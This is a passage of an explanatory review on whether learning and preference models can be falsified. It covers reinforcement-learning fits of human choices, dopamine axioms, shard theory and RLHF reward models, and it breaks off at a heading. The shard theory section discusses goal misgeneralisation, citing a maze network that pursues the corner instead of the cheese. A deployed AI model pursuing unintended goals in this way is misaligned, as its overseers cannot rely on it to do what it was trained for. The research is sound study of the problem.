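- *Win-stay, lose-switch*: she usually repeats a choice that paid off and usually switches after one that did not.
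- *Repetition*: she repeats her last choice with a fixed probability, whatever happened.

The repetition model fitted better, even though it ignores rewards. When fitting it, the analyst supplies the person's actual last choice before each prediction. Most people repeat their choices, so predicting the same choice as last time is usually right. After the swap, the model is wrong on the trial where the person changes their choice, and then it is right again. In a fresh simulation, it has only its own choices to repeat, so it never responds to the swap.

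The simulation exposes this problem because the model has to produce the whole sequence of choices. Testing on held-out data would probably miss it if the analyst again supplied the actual last choice before each prediction.

In a second comparison, Palminteri and colleagues fitted the standard learning model and a model that bases each choice on a weighted average of recent choices. The averaging model scored better but failed to reproduce the response to the swap. The standard model reproduced that response but not the strong dependence of each choice on the one before. Noise in the simulated person's values caused this dependence, but the standard model has noise only in the choice itself.

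Palminteri and colleagues treat a model's failure to reproduce an effect as definitive and a success as provisional, because someone may later find an effect the model can't produce. But a failure may refute only part of a model. In their own example, the simulated person did learn from prediction errors, so the model's failure to reproduce the dependence between her choices counts against an auxiliary assumption about where the noise enters, not against the learning rule.

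They also describe two experiments with real people. In the first, people judged sequences of up to 16 images. The two models compared each had one noise parameter, but one put the noise in the final choice and the other put it in each step of the judgement. The second model scored better, and simulations showed that this was because people's choices were more variable for longer sequences. Noise in each step produces that pattern, while noise in the final choice makes choices equally variable for short and long sequences.

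In the second experiment, participants learned about options that won or lost 50 cents with different probabilities, and their preferences were measured afterwards. If people learn values on an absolute scale, preference should rise steadily with average payoff, which ranged from −38 to +38 cents. It did not, and a model in which people learn an option's value relative to its context reproduced this deviation. Learned values would therefore have misled an analyst who used them to measure how much people want each payoff.

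In a survey of about 300 papers published since 2009, Palminteri and colleagues found that up to 82% of the modelling studies omitted such simulations. They accept that a study whose main finding concerns a parameter, such as faster learning from good outcomes than from bad, may rely on accurate recovery of that parameter instead. Relying on recovery is risky, as the repetition bonus shows, because recovery tests protect only against confusion with models that the analyst included.

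### The same people in three tasks

If a learning rate describes a person, it should carry over from one task to another. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* reports a test of this with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who each completed three tasks in one session.

| Task | What participants had to learn | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | Which of two flowers each of four butterflies prefers | A correct choice pays off 70% of the time, a wrong one 30% |
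| Boxes | Which of two boxes currently holds gold coins | The correct box pays off 75% of the time, the other never, and they swap without warning |
| Buttons | Which of three buttons goes with each of two to five pictures | Always truthful |

The noise parameters carried over between tasks to some extent. They changed with age in similar ways across tasks, and noise in one task helped predict the same person's noise in another, though less accurately than the method allowed. There was no evidence that learning rates and forgetting rates carried over, and some changed with age in opposite directions in different tasks.

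Part of the reason may be that different learning rates work best in different tasks. With truthful feedback, a single correct press identifies the right response, so a learning rate of 1 is ideal. In the butterfly task, a child with a learning rate of 1 would react to every misleading result. This explains why the average learning rate would vary between tasks, but not why the fastest learners in one task were not also the fastest in another.

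The learning rate may also reflect different mental processes in different tasks, such as memory in one and gradual learning in another. The fitted models also differed, so some of the mismatch may come from the models and not from the people. The model for the buttons task included a separate memory component, and the model for the butterflies task fixed the learning rate for bad outcomes in advance.

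These results could explain why earlier developmental studies contradict one another. Some found that learning rates rise with age, others that they fall, and others that they peak or dip in adolescence. An analyst who refits the learning rate for every task can accommodate all of these findings, just as economists can fit more games by re-estimating the noise for each one. But the fitted learning rate then poorly predicts what the same person will do in other tasks.

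### Brain imaging with the wrong learning rate

Finding prediction errors in the brain might seem to provide independent evidence for the model. Neuroscientists look for them using *model-based fMRI*. They fit a learning rate to a person's choices, use it to calculate the prediction error on each trial, and search brain scans for regions whose activity rises and falls with those errors. *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* (Wilson and Niv, 2015) examines how this analysis is affected if the fitted learning rate is wrong.

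Suppose activity in a region follows prediction errors calculated with the true rate α₁, and the analyst uses a different rate α₂. With both series standardised, the measured relationship shrinks in proportion to the correlation between them. If the chances of reward stay the same throughout a long experiment, that correlation is

(α₁ + α₂) × √((2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)) / (2(α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂))

The correlation is 0.98 for learning rates of 0.2 and 0.4, as in the canteen table, and still 0.79 for rates of 0.1 and 0.9. No pair of learning rates gives a correlation below about 0.71.

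Wilson and Niv then reanalysed two sets of brain scans, each from 16 people. In the first, they studied responses to an option that paid either nothing or 40 cents, with equal probability. They tried learning rates from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For most participants, the log-likelihood of the brain data differed by less than 2 between the best and worst rates, a difference that statisticians consider barely worth mentioning. In the second set, the payoffs drifted over time and the learning rate mattered more. The brain data favoured an average rate of 0.36, which Wilson and Niv call only suggestive.

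This means a badly fitted learning rate will rarely hide a signal from researchers who only want to locate it, but the scans are weak evidence for the model. When the learning rate approaches zero, a prediction error is the reward minus a constant. Activity in a region that responds only to reward will therefore correlate at 0.7 or more with the prediction errors from any learning rate, as long as the chances of reward don't change. Drifting payoffs can help, but then the assumed learning rate can change which signal a region seems to carry. In the second data set, activity in one region matched prediction errors when Wilson and Niv assumed a low learning rate, and matched values when they assumed a higher one.

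### Testing every prediction-error model at once

Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, avoid the learning rate. They took the same approach to prediction errors as they later took to costly attention, for which they gave conditions that apply whatever the cost function is. They wanted to test the hypothesis that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Many neuroscientists had drawn this conclusion from the way dopamine neurons responded in thirsty monkeys. When a monkey first received juice after a tone, its dopamine neurons responded to the juice. Once it had learned what the tone meant, they responded to the tone instead, and their activity dropped if the juice failed to arrive.

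Nobody can observe rewards or expectations directly, so researchers usually assume that reward is proportional to money or juice and that expectations follow a learning rule. Caplin and Dean object that a failed test may then refute only these added assumptions. Supporters of a rival theory, such as that dopamine signals how surprising or salient an event is, can also redefine salience until it fits the data. The rival signals may also be too alike to tell apart. When Caplin and Dean simulated one published experiment, the rewards and the prediction errors from two different learning rules were nearly the same.

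They asked instead what must be true of dopamine if any rewards and any expectations make the hypothesis correct. In their setting, a person holds a lottery with known probabilities and then learns which prize she has won. Three conditions are necessary:

- If one prize produces more dopamine than another when both come from the same lottery, it must do so for every lottery that could yield both.
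- If a prize produces more dopamine when it comes from one lottery than from another, the same must be true of every other prize that both lotteries could yield.
- All prizes that the person was certain to receive must produce the same amount.

With only two possible prizes, these conditions are also sufficient, so some rewards and expectations fit the data if and only if all the conditions hold. The table applies them to three imaginary signals in someone who wins or loses $5: the prize minus the lottery's average payoff, the probability that the result would not happen, and the prize itself.

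| Result (chance of winning) | Prediction error | Salience | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins (25%) | 7.5 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Wins (75%) | 2.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Loses (25%) | −2.5 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Loses (75%) | −7.5 | 0.75 | −5 |
| Wins (100%) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Loses (0%) | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Conditions violated | none | first and second | third |

In a brain-scanning experiment, Caplin and Dean used the same two prizes, with chances of winning of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. They looked at dopamine-rich regions: the ventral striatum on both sides and the medial prefrontal cortex. They called their data preliminary, but expected the data to confirm that activity in some areas is consistent with the basic prediction-error model.

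Passing this test would be more informative than a correlation with fitted prediction errors, because a signal for reward or salience alone should fail it. But brain scans are noisy and measure dopamine only indirectly. The third condition requires two responses to be equal, so a small or noisy experiment can pass it by failing to detect a difference. Caplin and Dean also selected brain areas that responded positively to prizes, which makes the first condition easier to satisfy.

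People in the experiment are told the probabilities, so it can't show how they learn. Someone whose brain produces a perfect prediction-error signal might still not use it to make choices.

### Repeated mistakes

Collins reanalysed choices from seven data sets with 594 participants in total, including children, older adults and people with schizophrenia. In most of the data sets, participants learned which of three keys went with each of two to six pictures. They saw each picture 10 to 15 times, and the feedback was always truthful. People can remember the answers for two or three pictures but not for all six, so any slower learning process should show up more clearly with six.

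Reinforcement learning predicts that people will avoid keys that have failed. Each picture has two wrong keys, so someone who makes a mistake should usually press the one she has pressed less often for that picture. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, the tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that included that many. In two data sets, mistakes made late in learning were more often ones that the person had already repeated.

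The existing model combined working memory with reinforcement learning. It reproduced the overall learning curves but predicted that people would keep avoiding their past mistakes, even when they had many pictures to learn. Setting the learning rate for bad outcomes to zero didn't fix this, because the model still avoided some errors through working memory. To match the data, the slow learning process had to favor repeating past mistakes.

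Collins therefore replaced reinforcement learning with a *habit* process, which strengthens the link between a picture and a key every time the person presses it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Suppose each key starts at 0.33, the learning rate is 0.1, and someone presses the same wrong key twice. Reinforcement learning lowers that key's value to 0.27, while the habit process raises its strength to 0.46.

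The model combining memory and habit fitted best in all six data sets with truthful feedback, and it reproduced the repeated mistakes in simulation. Two of its main rivals also have seven free parameters, so the choice of AIC over BIC can't have affected its comparisons with them. A similar model fitted best in the seventh data set, where the feedback was sometimes misleading.

A habit that ignores outcomes can't learn anything useful on its own. In simulations with two options, it performed at chance however often the better option was rewarded. But when memory guided some of the choices, the simulated person chose the better option more often, and habit then strengthened that preference. The resulting preferences looked much like those from reinforcement learning, which may explain why researchers had not noticed the difference in simpler tasks. The difference matters for inferring rewards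 because, under the habit model, people may keep pressing a key that has never been rewarded.

In Collins's general model, a parameter sets how the slow process counts a wrong answer. The process is standard reinforcement learning at 0 and pure habit at 1. When she fitted this parameter to the data, most people's values were high. An analyst could describe this result as reinforcement learning with an unusual response to failure, but the theory would then no longer predict that failure discourages repetition. Collins instead counts these people as evidence for habit, so the original prediction can still be refuted.

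Collins's results don't rule out reinforcement learning. A model with all three processes also reproduced the mistakes, though its extra complexity did not improve the score, and she accepts that some other version of reinforcement learning might explain them too. Part of the disagreement is about names, since her memory process learns from rewards by the same kind of update as reinforcement learning, only faster and with forgetting. Truthful feedback might also discourage people from using slow reward learning. Collins thinks this unlikely because researchers usually regard that process as automatic, and because the data with misleading feedback gave a similar result, though those data came from only 34 people.

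*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) also questions the whole class of models in which people gradually update a single number for each option. The researchers replaced parts of the standard model with neural networks, which can take almost any form, to find out which parts are needed to explain the data. They concluded that successful models need flexible memories of past events.

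*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes models that an AI system found for people choosing repeatedly among four options. The update for the option just chosen looked gradual at first, but the researchers could simplify it to replacing the old value with the latest reward, a learning rate of 1. The values of the other options drifted towards an average of recent rewards. This model predicts that the latest reward encourages people to repeat their choice, while all earlier rewards encourage them to switch. No learning rate in the standard model would produce this pattern, because an earlier reward from an option can only make that option more attractive.

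## The shard theory of human values

The learning models in the last section keep one number for each option, and the analyst fits a learning rate that controls how experience changes that number. Shard theory also starts from reinforcement, but its proponents state it in words. AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 to explain how people, and perhaps trained neural networks, come to want things.

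### Many influences instead of one reward function

When something rewarding happens, the brain strengthens the computations that led to it. Pope and Turner argue that this leaves a person with many separate influences on her decisions, called *shards*, rather than a single reward function that she maximises. Each shard becomes active in situations like those that formed it. A baby that has often tasted sugar after grabbing a juice bottle acquires a juice shard, which makes it reach for juice when it sees a similar bottle. Another shard may draw it towards interesting adults, so it may waver between an adult and the bottle.

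Shard theory rests on three assumptions: that most of the brain's circuits start out largely random, that the brain learns by predicting its own sensory input, and that it learns by reinforcement from a few simple, genetically specified reward circuits.

Suppose the canteen employee usually takes curry when she can smell it from the corridor, but often takes soup when she eats with colleagues. A model with one fixed reward per dish can't explain this. A shard theorist can say that the smell activates one shard and the colleagues activate another.

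### What the analyst can adjust

The theory has no agreed formula, but a toy version shows how it could be tested. Each active shard pushes her toward a dish and has a weight, and the probability that she follows a shard is proportional to its weight. In the table, the smell adds 3 to the weight for curry, and the colleagues add 1 to the weight for soup.

| Situation | Weight for curry | Weight for soup | Curry chosen |
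|---|---|---|---|
| No smell, alone | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Smell of curry, alone | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| No smell, with colleagues | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Smell of curry, with colleagues | 4 | 2 | 67% |

The first three rows determine the weights, so the fourth is a prediction. If she takes curry only 30% of the time in that situation, this version is wrong. But the analyst can repair it with a third shard, which recommends soup with a weight of 7.3 and becomes active only when she smells curry in company. With enough shards of this kind, the model can fit any choices.

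The theory does not limit the number of shards or how narrow they can be. One proponent cites his own aversion to taking COVID tests, which he thinks he acquired when a positive result meant isolating alone.

Shard theory also leaves the rule for combining shards unspecified. Suppose payday activates another curry shard, which on its own would raise the odds of curry from 1:1 to 2:1. If weights add, as in the table, smell and payday together give odds of 5:1, a probability of 83%. If each shard multiplies the odds instead, they give 8:1, or 89%.

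The reinforcement history gives the analyst the most freedom, because nobody has a record of every reward in a person's life. An analyst who finds an odd preference can assume whatever history would have produced it, much as a defender of utility maximisation can always find a utility function that fits.

### The request for falsifiable predictions

A reader of the original essay asked for predictions that an experiment could refute, perhaps about biases or moral decisions. The reply was that the best way to falsify the theory is to test its assumptions. If the brain did not learn by reinforcement, or if evolution had built most of the mind from specialised modules, the theory would be largely wrong. Testing the theory as a whole is harder, because a person's shards depend heavily on her past. Suitable histories could produce many arrangements of values, so the theory rules out few values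 or actions. According to the reply, this is as it should be, since people's values vary widely.

That last point is a weaker defense than it seems. A theory can allow for every value found in the population and still make specific predictions about what a person with a particular history will want. For example, the standard learning model predicts which dish that person will prefer once we know which meals were good. Shard theory could be equally strict if its proponents specified how histories lead to shards. Testing the theory's assumptions can't replace that specification, because the brain could learn by reinforcement and still end up with one reward function.

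In another discussion, a proponent argued that the theory does limit what we should expect. In well-known experiments, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. The theory attributes this to shards that past experience with authority had strengthened, so people should not become unusually obedient around chihuahuas. However, almost any account of obedience makes the same prediction. And if someone did obey orders only near chihuahuas, a defender could suppose that the person had learned to associate the dogs with authority, perhaps from a strict grandmother who owned one.

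One of the originators later conceded that calling the work a "theory" may have been a mistake, since it did not yet make precise predictions.

### Evidence from behaviour genetics

Another critic considers the theory falsifiable and thinks the evidence already contradicts it. A 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average *heritability* (the share of the variation among people that is due to genetic differences) of 49%. Growing up in the same family usually made a negligible difference. Studies put the heritability of political values at about 40%. The critic argues that these findings are incompatible with a brain that starts out nearly blank and learns its values from experience.

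However, heritability does not show how genes influence values. A child born with a strong response to approval would find pleasing others more rewarding and could acquire stronger shards for it. Her values would then be partly heritable even if no gene encoded them directly. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that everyone starts with the same reward circuits, which the critic takes the theory to imply.

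Shard theory's proponents also assume less of a blank slate than the charge suggests. Pope told AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that the genome specifies how the cortex is structured at birth, but that this specification contains little information about behaviour.

The small effect of family is harder to explain, because children in one home share many rewards and punishments. A defender can answer that each child's own experiences matter more. Twin studies can't test this, because they don't record what rewarded each child. The defence also gives the analyst another component to adjust if reward circuits differ between people.

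### Nine theses

At the end of 2022, a third critic divided the theory into nine theses. The table gives a result that would count against each thesis, where one exists. The eighth thesis concerns *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

| Thesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents are made of shards | Nothing, until someone defines a shard precisely enough to identify one |
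| 2. Shards mostly pursue things in the agent's model of the world, not sensations or reward | Agents that usually settle for the sensation when it comes without the thing |
| 3. Shards influence a planner in ways that reinforcement has shaped | No choice, because the thesis does not say how the planner combines them |
| 4. The reward function is a poor model of what a trained agent pursues | Agents that keep maximising the training reward in new situations |
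| 5. Shards that plan strategically take control | Nothing, until someone can identify these shards and measure their influence |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the order of experience and little on the network's architecture | The same values after different orders, or different values in different architectures given the same training |
| 7. Designers can reliably shape values through the schedule of rewards | Schedules that often produce values other than those announced beforehand |
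| 8. Goal misgeneralisation is not a separate problem for alignment | Nothing directly, since this is mainly advice on how to divide up research |
| 9. The theory describes how human values form | Evidence against its assumptions about the brain |

Five of the nine therefore have observable consequences, but the first thesis, on which most of the others depend, does not.

The critic makes a rival prediction about the fourth. As developers train AI systems on more varied tasks, fewer substitutes for reward will match it perfectly, so training should favour agents that pursue something close to reward itself. On the sixth and seventh, the critic points to small networks that learned a form of clock arithmetic. One architecture used three to five frequencies and another used up to 50. Networks with the same architecture and training data also settled on different frequencies when they started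 from different random numbers. This suggests that architecture and chance both matter, although these networks learned methods of arithmetic rather than values.

### A maze-solving network

Researchers know a network's entire training history, so they can test the theory on networks without guessing at past rewards. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised, studied a network that an earlier team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 region, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead.

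They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to cheese and corner separated at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression with three distances predicted the outcome in held-out mazes with 82.4% accuracy. The distances were:

- from the cheese to the corner, in a straight line
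- from the fork to the cheese, in steps
- from the fork to the cheese, in a straight line

The researchers concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context. They chose these three measures from eleven because their effects were robust across analyses, so the accuracy may be slightly overstated.

They also looked inside the network and found that 11 of 128 *channels* (grids of numbers that roughly map the maze) about halfway through it tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single number out of 32,768 often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts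 of the network also track it.

### Could a single reward function explain the mazes?

The effect of straight-line distance is more informative than the existence of two goals, because one reward function can value both the cheese and the corner. Suppose the cheese is ten steps from the fork in each of two mazes. In one maze the path is a straight corridor, and in the other it winds and ends two squares from the fork. If the network attached fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discounted both by the number of steps, it should treat the two mazes alike, provided the corner is equally many steps away in both. But Mini and colleagues found that the network was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps.

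This counts against that simple reward function, although the evidence is not entirely stable. The effect mostly held in more than a dozen networks with different training regions, but when the team repeated the analysis on a second set of 10,000 runs, this distance failed to predict the outcome in some regressions.

A less restricted reward function could fit easily. The analyst could add a bonus for being near the cheese in a straight line, or use the logarithm of the network's own action probabilities as the reward. Cao and colleagues showed that the second option will fit any such policy. The channels aren't evidence for one account over the other either, because a network that maximised one reward for reaching cheese would also have to represent where the cheese was.

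The results put shard theory at some risk of refutation, because one of its originators had predicted beforehand that an agent trained in similar mazes would learn separate tendencies, such as going right and going towards a red exit. But the earlier team had already reported that its networks sometimes preferred the corner, and the prediction didn't specify how often the agent would follow each tendency.

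In a discussion of the results, a sceptic predicted that a slightly different training process, such as one where the cheese appeared in both the top-right and bottom-right corners, would produce a network that nearly always found the cheese. He asked what shard theory predicted about the remaining failures. The proponent replied that the network would probably go far to the right, either up or down. It might have learned a general tendency to go right, one shard for each corner, or something else. Even with the complete training history, the proponent could not say how many shards there would be.

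### Later tests

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* tests a narrower claim, that cheese influences a maze-solving network's decisions only within a certain area around the cheese. This claim is easier to refute, because any influence outside that area would contradict it. The study also describes the mechanistic definition of a shard as an open question.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports a master's project at the University of Cape Town that bears on one of shard theory's claims, though it was not designed to test the theory. Proponents of the theory had suggested that an agent's goals consist of small circuits that researchers can manipulate separately. In the project, researchers trained a smaller network to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. When they removed the locks, the network could have gone straight to the gem,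 but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

In the network's later layers, the same channels were active for all four targets, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every value in one layer made the network go for the green key first 94% of the time. These results count against separate circuits for each target, at least in this network, although the first layer did contain some specialised detectors. The preference for the blue key fits the idea that agents keep pursuing what used to lead to reward, but it also fits a single reward function that gives the blue key the highest value. Most of the results come from one saved version of one small network, and the added values pushed it outside its normal range.

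### Fixing the shards before the choices

For a choice to count against shard theory, its proponents would have to specify several things before seeing it:

- which events count as rewards, and what the agent perceived when they happened
- how those events determine the number of shards and their initial strength
- how similar a new situation must be to an old one to activate a shard
- how the agent combines shards that recommend different actions

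For a network, the training record supplies the first item. The sceptic's two-corner maze could then test the rest. A proponent who expected one shard for each corner would measure how often the network goes to each corner when there is no cheese. They would then use a rule chosen in advance to predict what it does when cheese appears at various distances. If the network usually stopped halfway up the right-hand side, that would refute the hypothesis of one shard per corner. To show that shards are needed, the predictions would also have to be more accurate than those of a single reward function with fixed values for the cheese and the corners.

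An experimenter can create a small part of a person's learning history, although nobody can reconstruct an adult's history in this way. Participants could learn in one setting that an unfamiliar symbol brings a reward when a tone sounds, and in another that a different symbol brings a reward when a light is on. The experimenter would measure how strongly the tone and the light each affect their choices, then present both together for the first time. As in the last row of the canteen table, the theory would have to predict the result without adding a shard for the combination.

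## Reward models trained on human comparisons

The maze network in the last section learned from a reward for reaching the cheese, which a programmer could write as a rule. Nobody can write such a rule for a good chatbot answer, so developers ask people which of two answers is better. They train a separate network, the *reward model*, to score answers in a way that fits those judgements, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

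The reward model usually starts out as a language model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often add a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into choice probabilities, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

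loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer's score is 1 higher than the rejected one's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

### Which judgements could refute the model

If the network is flexible enough to give any answer any score, and each prompt comes with only one pair of answers, no judgements can contradict the Bradley-Terry formula. Testing the formula requires at least three answers to the same prompt, with all three pairs compared.

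Recording which answer appeared first also helps. Suppose people choose the first answer 60% of the time, whichever answer it is. They then choose A 60% of the time in one order and 40% in the other. The difference in scores is the same in both orders, so no scores fit. The analyst could repair the model by adding one term for position, like the home-advantage term in models of baseball games. If nobody records the order, the bias can't be detected and the two answers look equally good.

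Low accuracy on held-out comparisons is much weaker evidence, because annotators disagree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement of 81% on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones when people did all the labelling. If people choose the better answer in each pair 75% of the time, a reward model with exactly the right probabilities will predict only 75% of their choices. A model that gave each of those answers a 99% chance of being chosen would be just as accurate. To tell the two models apart, the analyst has to check their probabilities, for example by taking all the pairs where a model gives one answer a 75% chance and counting how often people choose that answer.

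### What the scores mean when the formula is wrong

Training produces scores whether or not the Bradley-Terry formula is true. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones. The closest probabilities are those with the smallest average divergence from the real ones, where each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data.

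The scores therefore depend on which comparisons the developers chose to collect. The canteen employee prefers curry to soup 73.1% of the time, soup to salad 73.1% of the time, and curry to salad only 60% of the time. Even if these preferences stay the same, the fitted gap between curry and salad changes with the mix of comparisons. It is close to 2 if nearly all the data compare curry with soup or soup with salad, 0.93 if there are equal numbers of all three comparisons, and 0.41 if nearly all the data compare curry with salad.

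Pukdee and colleagues also trained networks on two kinds of simulated data, one that followed the formula and one that broke it. They designed the data so that the same scores were the best fit for both. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to that shared target in both cases, so an analyst could not have told the cases apart from the scores alone. The average error in the predicted probabilities, however, was 2.8 percentage points when the formula was true and 6.6 when it was false.

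Some ways of collecting data, by contrast, guarantee that the formula fits. Suppose a developer creates comparisons by taking the "chosen" answer from a good source and the "rejected" answer, independently, from a bad one. The good source produces answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the bad source with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. In the resulting data, A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 5 to 1. A beats C with odds of 15 to 1, which is the product of the other two odds, as the formula requires. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the formula fits for any two sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the good source to its probability in the bad one, so a perfect fit is no evidence about anyone's preferences. They also warn that the formula may fail if the developer instead creates each good answer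 by editing the bad one, because the two answers are then not independent.

Cleaning the data can also remove evidence against the model. The Skywork pipeline looks for groups of similar prompts and answers where the labels conflict or form cycles, then corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This may well remove mistakes, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that agreement rose to 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones when people and language models shared the labelling. But if some people do have cyclic preferences, the pipeline treats those as errors too. Testing whether preferences are transitive therefore requires the labels from before the cleaning.

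### Cycles in real comparisons

Chance alone produces some cycles among single judgements, so a cycle does not refute the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A beats B with probability 0.731, B beats C with probability 0.731 and A beats C with probability 0.881, judging each pair once gives a cycle 12.7% of the time. But the model requires the two possible cycles to be equally common, which here means 6.4% each. If A beat C only 60% of the time, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A would occur 21% of the time and its reverse only 4%. Repeated judgements of the same three answers could reveal that imbalance.

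Some sets of three judgements can't form a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a large set of human preferences between long answers to questions, gives the example of a judge who prefers B to both A and C, which rules out a cycle however the judge compares A with C. In its tests of language models as judges, GPT-4o's preferences formed cycles 4.7% of the time, Llama-4's 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's 15.3%. A judge who flipped coins would form cycles in 25% of all triples, or 50% of those in which the first two judgements leave a cycle possible.

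An average can hide a few very inconsistent cases. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) used summaries of 30 documents by eight systems, again with language models as judges. Cycles were rare overall, but 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one, depending on the judge. For one document, 17 of the 56 possible triples (30.4%) formed cycles, more than coin flips would produce on average. The worst cases were typically documents whose summaries differed only slightly in quality, which is also where the Bradley-Terry model predicts the most cycles.

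A stricter test allows for this noise. If choices come from comparing scores plus independent, identically distributed errors from any distribution, then preferences must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. When A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, the probability that A beats C must be at least as high as the larger of those two probabilities. The employee's 73.1%, 73.1% and 60% violate this condition, so replacing the logistic curve with another would not make the model fit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the condition on language models' choices and rejected it for every combination of model and data set (p < 0.01).

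These three results matter for reward models that learn from language models' judgements, which developers often use because they are cheap. The results don't show how often one person's preferences form cycles.

Majority preferences raise a separate problem because they can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward function gives every majority-preferred answer the higher score if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. This condition is weaker than the Bradley-Terry formula. The employee's three percentages would satisfy it because they contain no cycle, even though no Bradley-Terry scores reproduce them.

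Pairwise data also cannot be used to identify which types of people are in the pool. If half of the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50 to 50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the annotators in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that an analyst needs rankings of at least three answers to recover the mix of preferences.

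### Models that allow cycles

Some developers have responded by replacing the single score. The *General Preference Model* gives each answer a list of 2d numbers. It calculates the log-odds between two answers by multiplying their numbers together so that the result changes sign when the answers swap places. With two numbers per answer, we can draw each answer as an arrow from a common point. An answer beats any other whose arrow is less than 180 degrees clockwise from its own, so three answers with arrows spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle.

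This version can't represent a fourth answer that beats all three. The fourth answer could do so only if the other three arrows lay within the same half-circle, and arrows within a half-circle can't form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that longer lists allow such a winner for some cycles, but that no fixed length allows one for every cycle. That would be a strange restriction on preferences, since three flawed answers could easily form a cycle while everyone prefers a fourth. The paper's *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic* model removes this restriction by adding an ordinary Bradley-Terry score, which can be set high enough for the fourth answer to win.

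This freedom removes restrictions that made the Bradley-Terry model testable. If each of K answers has a list of m numbers, and those numbers can take any value, counting by rank as in the canteen example gives (K − m)(K − m − 1)/2 remaining restrictions. The table shows this count for ten answers with all 45 pairs compared.

| Model | Numbers per answer | Restrictions left |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 36 |
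| General Preference Model, d = 1 | 2 | 28 |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, d = 1 | 3 | 21 |
| General Preference Model, d = 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, d = 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, d = 4 | 9 | 0 |

The hybrid model in the paper fixes the length of each arrow, so it has somewhat more restrictions than the table shows. But the general pattern holds: the model allows cycles and remains testable when d is small, but fits any probabilities for a given set of answers once d is large enough.

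All these models still exclude order effects, because the log-odds of A over B must be the negative of the log-odds of B over A. An annotator who favours whichever answer comes first refutes every model in the table, including the last.

### What people judge in a clip of behaviour

People usually judge complete chatbot answers, but developers training robots and game-playing agents have often asked people to compare two short clips of behaviour, which may end before anything important happens. Fitting a reward model to these comparisons requires an assumption about what people are judging.

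Most early work assumed that people compare the *summed reward*, the total of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues argued that people judge by *regret* instead, meaning how much worse the behaviour was than the best available. If each action has a certain outcome, then

regret = value of the start − (rewards in the clip + value of the end)

where the value of a situation is the most reward obtainable from there on. A clip that contains only optimal actions has a regret of zero. Both accounts put the result into the logistic formula.

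*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed a third account, the *bootstrapped return*, in which people add up the rewards in the clip and then add the reward they expect after it ends. That expectation may reflect mistaken beliefs.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 for each step and earns 50 on its final step into the destination. With n steps to go, the best total is 51 − n. The three accounts disagree about these two clips:

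| Clip | Summed reward | Regret | Reward plus expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van goes from 3 steps away to 5 steps away | −2 | 48 − (−2 + 46) = 4 | −2 + 46 = 44 |
| Van goes from 10 steps away to 8 steps away | −2 | 41 − (−2 + 43) = 0 | −2 + 43 = 41 |
| Preferred clip | neither | the second | the first |

In the last column, the person rewards the first van for still being close to its destination, even though it is driving the wrong way.

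### Can comparisons of clips identify the reward?

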